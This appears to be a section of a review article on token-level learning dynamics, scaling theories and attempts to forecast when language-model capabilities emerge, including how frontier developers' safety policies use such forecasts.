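Whole tasks can behave differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. When they varied depth, no run did well with fewer than three layers. At three layers, a group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly, but most runs failed until the networks were larger. The successful and failed runs still formed separate groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous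 measure.

In that experiment, each run had either found a general method for addition or had not. Partial progress on single tokens suggests more gradual learning, but only if it occurs within individual runs. If half of the runs had learned a token completely and the other half had not learned it at all, their average would also look like partial progress.

### Learning times across a hundred training runs

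*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) is a much larger study of single tokens. It covers more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and tracks the loss on individual tokens along three axes.

| Axis | Runs | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 main run, 2 more to compare seeds | 1.5 billion parameters | up to 300 billion tokens |
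| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | a factor of 12 in computation per token |

To each token's loss they fitted an S-shaped curve,

ℓ(a) = ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is the position along the axis, Δ is the size of the drop and λ is its sharpness. The midpoint τ is the token's learning time, and the middle 80 percent of the drop spans a distance of 4.4/λ along the axis. The curve's slope is a pulse centred on τ, so the token contributes to the fall in average loss only around its learning time.

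Wang and colleagues aligned the pulses of all the tokens and averaged them into one standard pulse. They then placed a copy of it at each token's learning time and added up the copies. The sum closely matched the rate at which the average loss fell, on all three axes. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. By this account, the average loss follows a power law because of when tokens are learned, and the course of learning on any one token hardly matters.

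Models learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages early and code last. They learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that need a long context. This fits the quanta theory's assumption about learning order, whereas the manifold theory doesn't predict any order.

Wang and colleagues used an arithmetic task in which they could control the difficulty of the examples. When expressions of every length were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of as a power law. When they gave more weight to examples that the model was about to learn, the drops in loss came earlier but kept the same height and shape. A similar change to the training text of a 290-million-parameter language model made its validation loss fall 11 percent faster. When a model learns to predict a token therefore depends on the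 mixture of training data as well as on the token.

### How much the S-shaped fits establish

The match with the average curve is strong evidence that learning times are widely spread, but much weaker evidence that each token is learned suddenly. If the loss on every token took twice as long to drop, the standard pulse would be twice as wide, but the sum would hardly change as long as the pulse stayed narrow compared with the spread of learning times. Wang and colleagues call the exact shape of the pulse secondary.

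How sharply the loss on single tokens falls has to be judged from the fits to those tokens, but the paper doesn't report how well the S-curve fits individual tokens or test it against a smoother alternative. The R² values in its appendix (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) range from 0.955 to 0.988, but they are for the reconstructed average in a 19-million-parameter model, under four combinations of data and tokenizer. The appendix also shows 50 raw curves with clear drops, which Wang and colleagues selected for a strong signal.

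Even a good fit would not show whether learning is abrupt or gradual, because with a small λ the formula describes a long, gentle decline. It would be most useful to compare the formula with the curve Brill derives, in which the loss on a cluster stays level and then declines as a power law. The two curves look alike at first, but the formula's S-curve then flattens quickly while Brill's keeps falling slowly. Wang and colleagues have released a million token trajectories, so other researchers could make this comparison now.

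The formula also allows each token only one drop in loss. Michaud and colleagues saw most tokens improve at several model sizes. An S-curve fitted to such a token would give one learning time somewhere among the steps, and the other steps would count as noise. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to extract the main drop and don't claim that learning follows it exactly. They suggest that a token's learning time is set by the last of the regularities needed to predict it. In the parity tasks of Minniti and colleagues, however, learning the first regularity already removed more than a third of the loss.

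For whole passages of text, Wang and colleagues switched to a smooth curve, fitting a power law to the loss on each passage. They extrapolated these curves and gave more training weight to the passages with the largest predicted improvement, which sped up training by about 12 percent. Learning at the level of a passage was therefore gradual enough for a smooth extrapolation to be useful. This is consistent with individual tokens being learned suddenly, because the loss on a passage averages over many tokens learned at different times.

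The evidence from seeds is also limited. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the loss on a given token fell at about the same step in three runs with different seeds, so the learning times are unlikely to be noise. But the timing of a slow decline could match across seeds just as well, so the match doesn't show that the declines were sudden. Michaud's check concerned drops in loss between one model size and the next, which might mean that the larger model had learned a token the smaller one had not. Wang and colleagues report no comparison of seeds across model sizes, so those drops could still be noise.

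In their arithmetic task, they also compared the order in which examples were learned under two data mixtures. The two orders had a correlation of 0.87, but they agreed less on examples learned late, which matter most for predicting what a longer training run will add.

### From sudden tokens to sudden abilities

Even if models learned every token in an instant, abilities could still improve gradually, just as a task does when its quanta are far apart in the learning order. An ability such as writing correct code involves a great many different predictions, and it appears suddenly only if the model learns many of them at about the same time. (An exact-match score can make it look sudden in either case, as the mirage critique showed.)

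Neither Michaud and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether related tokens are learned at about the same time. Wang and colleagues give the mean learning time for code, but the mean could be late whether code was learned in a short burst or gradually over most of the run.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split up the average loss and grouped examples to find abrupt improvements that are not visible in the average. They linked some of these improvements to specific concepts, in ordinary language as well as synthetic data. This is good evidence that groups of related predictions sometimes improve together. Since the method searches for abrupt changes, it can't measure what share of learning is abrupt.

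The best task-level evidence is about the order in which models learn tasks. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were elementary, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined elementary tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and mostly learned combined tasks after their components.

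So different models learn tasks in a consistent order, as the quanta theory assumes, and that order reflects dependencies that the original theory left out. But Liu and colleagues measured the order of learning, not how suddenly models learned each task. Their threshold doesn't distinguish a task whose score rises slowly to 80 percent from one whose score jumps there. The agreement across models also disappeared when they defined the threshold relative to each model's own best score.

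Michaud wrote in January 2026 that no clean experiment could yet falsify the quanta hypothesis. To come close, researchers could choose a skill and list the tokens that need it before looking at any losses. These tokens could be, for example, the digits that follow a carry in written sums. The researchers would then train many models from different seeds at closely spaced sizes and compare the losses on those tokens in individual runs.

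If the skill is a single quantum, each run's loss on these tokens should be either high or low, with few runs in between, and a run that succeeds on one token should succeed on the others. If the skill improves smoothly, the losses in all the runs should pass through intermediate values together as the models grow. Zhao and colleagues needed hundreds of runs at each size to see their two groups clearly, so for now the experiment is practical only with small models and the skills they can learn.

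## Attempts to forecast when an ability will appear

Safety planners need to know which ability a model will acquire, and at what scale or date. They need the forecast early enough to prepare tests and safeguards. False alarms have to be rare, because developers will ignore forecasts that are usually wrong.

Under the quanta theory's rule for learning from data, a model learns a skill after training on about τ/p tokens, where τ is the number of examples it needs and p is the fraction of tokens that depend on the skill. If one token in a billion depends on the skill (p = 10^−9) and the model needs 1,000 examples, the skill should appear after about 10^12 tokens.

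Suppose researchers know p and τ only to within a factor of ten either way. The skill could then appear anywhere between 10^10 and 10^14 tokens, a factor of 100 either side of the estimate. If the two errors are independent, both are unlikely to be that large at once, but the range is still a factor of about 26 either way. Developers usually increase model size and training text together, so compute grows roughly as the square of the number of tokens, and an error of a factor of 100 in tokens becomes a factor of 10,000 in compute. If training compute grew fivefold each year, an error that large would shift the forecast date by nearly six years in either direction.

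For a real ability, a factor of ten may be optimistic. Estimating p requires finding the tokens that depend on a skill no model has yet learned. The gradient method in the original quanta paper can't do this, because it groups tokens that a model already predicts well. An estimate of τ would have to come from skills models learned earlier, on the assumption that the new one is no harder. The rule is also inexact when experimenters control both quantities, since networks in the parity task learned rare skills sooner than the rule predicts.

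Nobody appears to have published a τ/p forecast for a named ability in a real language model and then checked it.

Once researchers have fitted the exponent 4/d, they can use the manifold theory to estimate a larger model's average loss, but the formula does not cover abilities. To predict abilities from loss, a planner needs a record of what models could do at each level of loss, and that record ends with the best model trained so far. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ. It adds that those abilities can still be hard to predict, and cites an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably.

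Extrapolating the loss itself also requires care. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying training settings such as the learning rate. They could see no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

### Forecasts in controlled tasks

A forecast much like τ/p does work in the parity task, where the experimenter sets the frequencies. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, used five skills, the rarest about 13 times less common than the most common. They approximated the network with a simple model in which the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters. As one parameter grows, the other grows faster, so the strength R_k of skill k follows an S-curve over training time T:

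R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) × e^(−2ηp_k B²ST)).

Here S is full strength, η is the learning rate, and B accounts for the extra time a real network needs to discover which bits matter. The time a skill takes to reach half strength is inversely proportional to its frequency p_k, as in the quanta theory. Nam and colleagues set B² to 1/22 by fitting a network that learned a single skill. With that one number, the formula predicted when each of the five skills would emerge in a two-layer network. They made similar predictions for the amount of data and network width, again calibrating only on the first skill.

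This success depended on the skills being independent and equally hard, and on their frequencies being known. It also depended on the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the parameters. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks with Adam, a widely used optimiser. The task that was ten times rarer took only about twice as long to learn.

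They explain this with a simplified model whose optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient. The common skill determines the direction of almost every parameter change until the network has learned it, and the network learns the rare skill quickly only after that. The rare skill therefore takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is. In the same model, plain gradient descent gave a learning time close to 1/p, and Adam gave a time in between.

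The forecast can be badly wrong when learning one skill depends on learning others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on a composite task, the parity of 16 bits, which splits into four component tasks of 4 bits each. With a budget of two billion samples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task when it made up a fifth of the data and its components made up the rest. None of 40 learned it when it made up all of the data. By the τ/p rule, the second group should have needed only a fifth as many samples as the first.

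They call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real training. If it occurs there, a developer could make an ability appear earlier by adding data on its components, without adding any examples of the ability itself. A forecast based on how often the ability itself appears in the training data would not predict the earlier appearance.

Minniti and colleagues' revised rule allows for such cases by making learning time proportional to difficulty divided by frequency. When tasks were equally complex, their networks still tended to learn the more common ones first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The networks learned combined tasks after their components when the combined tasks were 1.1 times as common as the components, and mostly before them when the combined tasks were five times as common. But difficulty changes as the network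 learns, and nobody knows how to measure it in advance for a skill that no model has.

### A warning from inside the network

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) instead looked for a sign inside the model that an ability was about to appear. The ability was copying repeated sequences. If the tokens A B occurred earlier in a text and A occurs again, the model should predict B. The component that does this, called an induction head, relies on a previous-token head, which links each token to the one before it.

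Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different random seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages, and set an alarm to go off when the previous-token signal passed a fixed threshold. Networks that triggered the alarm earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 percent of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

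The forecast is less impressive than the correlation suggests, because all 30 networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Always guessing the midpoint would have been off by at most 875 steps. Still, Howe's forecast intervals were only 300 steps wide, and they contained the step at which copying appeared for all 15 networks held out for testing. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on two new set-ups, where the intervals contained the correct step for 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 networks.

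To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of the 15 in the first experiment set off the alarm. Howe then built a language in which knowing the previous token was useful for something other than copying. In this language, the simple rule gave false alarms on all 10 networks that could not learn to copy. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying at the same evaluation, gave none. For networks that did learn to copy in this language, the combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

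Seeing no false alarms in only 10 blocked networks is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 26 percent. The combined rule gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked networks in the language-model experiments, which lowers that limit to about 9 percent if the networks are comparable.

Halving the learning rate more than doubled the 975-step gap. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found it more reliable to predict that a network learns to copy at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. An interval based on this rule then correctly predicted the step for all five new networks at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

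Neither scaling theory contributes to this method, which uses no skill frequencies or intrinsic dimension. It works because interpretability researchers had already established how models copy earlier text. Calling the previous-token head a quantum that the induction head builds on doesn't improve the forecast.

Howe also found that the precursor appeared before the ability in publicly released models. A version of OLMo-2 saved after a billion tokens had a previous-token head but could not yet copy, and the next version Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens, could. This was the expected order, but the two versions were too far apart to test the timing. Howe acknowledges that nobody knows of a precursor for most dangerous abilities. A frontier developer also has only one training run, and no blocked runs on which to measure false alarms.

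### Forecasts for frontier models

The best-known early forecast for a frontier model came from OpenAI in 2023. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on a set of programming problems from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The prediction was accurate, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. It also extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate, which researchers can estimate only if small models sometimes solve the problem, so it forecast improvement in an ability the small models already had.

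*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tried to forecast abilities that were still absent. Giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. The researchers measured how this shift depended on the amount of extra training data, and used that to estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without extra training. In some cases they could predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

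Later forecasts relied more on trends over time. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on past results. To make their forecasts, they used a model's release date to estimate its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and then used the rating to estimate its benchmark scores. This needed no theory of scaling, and it gave a useful forecast of a score. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, and the best published result at that point was about 81 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

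Such trends can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Since April 2024 the best score has risen about 90 percent faster than before, so extending the old trend would have predicted only about half of the later gain. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

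### Reinforcement learning and better algorithms

Both scaling theories describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes after it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan co-wrote the paper that introduced the manifold theory and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

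Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures.

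In the quanta theory, when a model learns a skill depends on how often the pretraining text requires it. A skill that is rare in that text may come up in every reinforcement-learning exercise, so its frequency in the text no longer determines when the model learns it. Using its frequency in the exercises instead would not correct the prediction, because a model gets no reward to learn from on a problem it never solves, however often the problem appears. The manifold theory's exponent describes average error on text, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without reducing that error.

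The theories compare models of different sizes trained in the same way, so they do not account for better algorithms. A new architecture or training method may reduce the number of examples a skill requires, or the number of parameters it takes up, and neither theory predicts by how much. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A planner would therefore also have to forecast algorithmic progress to turn a forecast in tokens or parameters into a date.

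Even average loss can be hard to forecast by date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the same held-out data from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls as much in less than two months as it used to in a year. The scaling laws relate loss to resources rather than to dates, so this acceleration doesn't contradict them.

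OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published those measurements to argue for using loss in safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several difficulties that Pachocki named, including the lack of a link between loss and evaluations that developers can act on, and the unknown floor of the loss. The floor matters because both theories predict only the loss above it.

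Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game a limit on loss, since they could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would do badly on every token containing that letter, so its average loss would make it look weaker than it was.

### Use in safety planning

The quanta account may not cover some important mechanisms, even during pretraining. Michaud has conjectured that the mechanisms most relevant to safety may be widely used but hard to learn. If one token in a thousand used such a mechanism and the model needed 1,000 examples to learn it, the τ/p rule would predict that it appears after a million tokens, almost at the start of training. The mechanism could appear much later than forecast, and the many abilities that depend on it might then improve together.

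In their safety frameworks, companies describe dangerous abilities in terms that don't fit either theory. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical or biological weapons. No obvious set of tokens corresponds to that ability, so nobody can measure its use frequency. Developers can test for it more directly, for instance by asking novices to simulate the steps with and without a model's help.

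Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combines such tests with forecasts. The October 2024 version, which Anthropic has since revised, called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as well as training operations. Anthropic used calendar time for the fine-tuning improvements because it had no precise way to measure their effect. Assessors also informally forecast how likely further training was to improve the test results before the next round.

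More recently, Anthropic tracked a combined capability score over time in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under the policy, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, so it can estimate a model's score from only some of the benchmarks. An unexpected rise in that score would be a reason to test sooner, but it would not show which ability to test for.

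The fourfold interval in the 2024 policy happens to match the longest range over which Snell and colleagues could forecast, so in the best cases their method could forecast as far as the next assessment. A signal like Howe's could prompt a test partway through a training run, but only for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand.
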